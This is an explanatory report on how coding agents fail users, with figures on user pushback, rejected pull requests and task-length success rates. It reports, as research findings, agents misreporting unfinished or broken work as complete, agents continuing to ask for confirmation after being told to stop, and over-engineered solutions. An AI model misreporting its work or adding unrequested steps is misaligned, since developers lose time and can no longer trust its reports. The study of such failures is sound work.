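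People often interrupted the agent before it started building, when changing direction takes little work. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was handing over a finished plan, although this made up only 0.1% of all actions. People rarely changed their overall goal during a session. They did so in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code that was kept, and in 8.0% of the others. A model assigned these labels, and in a test it agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time.

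Users also pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the causes of 16,118 such episodes from 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. An episode could have more than one cause. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's results and leaves out undetermined causes.

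| Cause of the problem | All sessions | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction was vague, incomplete or inconsistent | 15.4% | 17.7% | 11.2% |
| Agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | 30.0% | 48.5% |
| Could not be determined | 26.9% | 29.0% | 22.9% |
| Underspecified instructions as a share of identified causes | 19% | 23% | 13% |

One developer asked for "pagination", meaning numbered pages, but got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. Underspecified requests like this were behind 44% of the episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. But agents more often broke a rule that the developer had stated clearly, for example by continuing to ask for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop.

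The difference between editors and the command line counts against the growing-share view. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people tend to work closely with an agent in an editor and delegate broader tasks on the command line. Yet underspecified instructions accounted for a smaller share of the problems on the command line. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups also used different agents for different kinds of work, and task length was not measured for either group.

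The records also overrepresent conformance errors, because they contain only problems that a developer complained about during the session, and a missing requirement may not be noticed until later. The causes were hard to judge, with two human annotators agreeing on them 65% of the time.

### Contributions that nobody wanted

Unwanted features are probably the clearest requirements errors among rejected contributions, but they are uncommon. They were the reason for 24 (4%) of the 600 rejections in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*. Faulty or incomplete code and failed automated checks accounted for 133 (22%), and duplicates of other work for 142. Another 228 closed without meaningful human review.

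Among the 334 that had an identifiable reason other than neglect, the share for unwanted features rises to 7%. Even that may overstate how much work was unwanted, because at least one comment in this category was about how the work was delivered. The maintainer objected that the change was "a LOT to review" and asked for smaller pieces.

Other studies of rejections add little to the count. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists ambiguous requirements among 14 reasons for rejecting 306 fixes, but the most common reason was long inactivity, at 17.3%. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* identified some contributions that failed because the agent had no access to private data or to code stored elsewhere. A better description of the desired result would not solve that problem.

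Merged pull requests from coding agents also show few visible disputes about what to build. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 364 merged agentic pull requests and found that 79.1% were merged without any visible revision at a reviewer's request. In 15.4%, reviewers gave feedback or made changes themselves, commonly to address missing tests, the setup of automated checks or project conventions. Presumably the developer who started the agent had already decided what was worth building and discarded any results not worth keeping.

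Rejected contributions tend to be larger than merged ones, by a small to moderate margin. But *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* does not break down its rejection reasons by size, and a larger change gives a maintainer more reasons of every kind to object.

### Task length and reviewers' time

People are giving agents longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had made at least one request for work that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

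OpenAI, which makes the agents, has also published results by task length for research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% and 13% in March.

Longer tasks failed or needed help more often, but the increase was smaller than a constant failure rate would predict. At the constant rate that Ord first assumed, agents that completed 46% of the shorter tasks unaided would complete only 21% of tasks twice as long. The type of work made a larger difference than length did. Agents completed 79% of tasks unaided when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing the software that runs finished models. None of these figures shows whether the researchers who helped were fixing a bug or changing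 the goal. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that high-level planning was a small part of what the agents did, which suggests that researchers kept most of the planning decisions.

There is even less evidence about how reviewers spend their time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that some developers have other agents review the work first. One said that by the time they looked at a change, agents had already checked it for obvious mistakes and "deviations from the task specification". This would raise the share of human review that goes to requirements.

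But developers still spend a lot of attention on ordinary mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 41% often saw agents report work as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 41% complained of over-engineered solutions. Half said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five kinds of supervision were very or extremely demanding.

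The available account of projects lasting weeks is a forecast, in which a researcher at METR (2026) imagined a six-week research project with only about 8 hours of agent work, apart from running the experiments. The project would spend days or weeks waiting for peer review, data collection from people, and training runs. Some of the peer review would address whether the research question was the right one, but much of the waiting would involve no requirements decisions.
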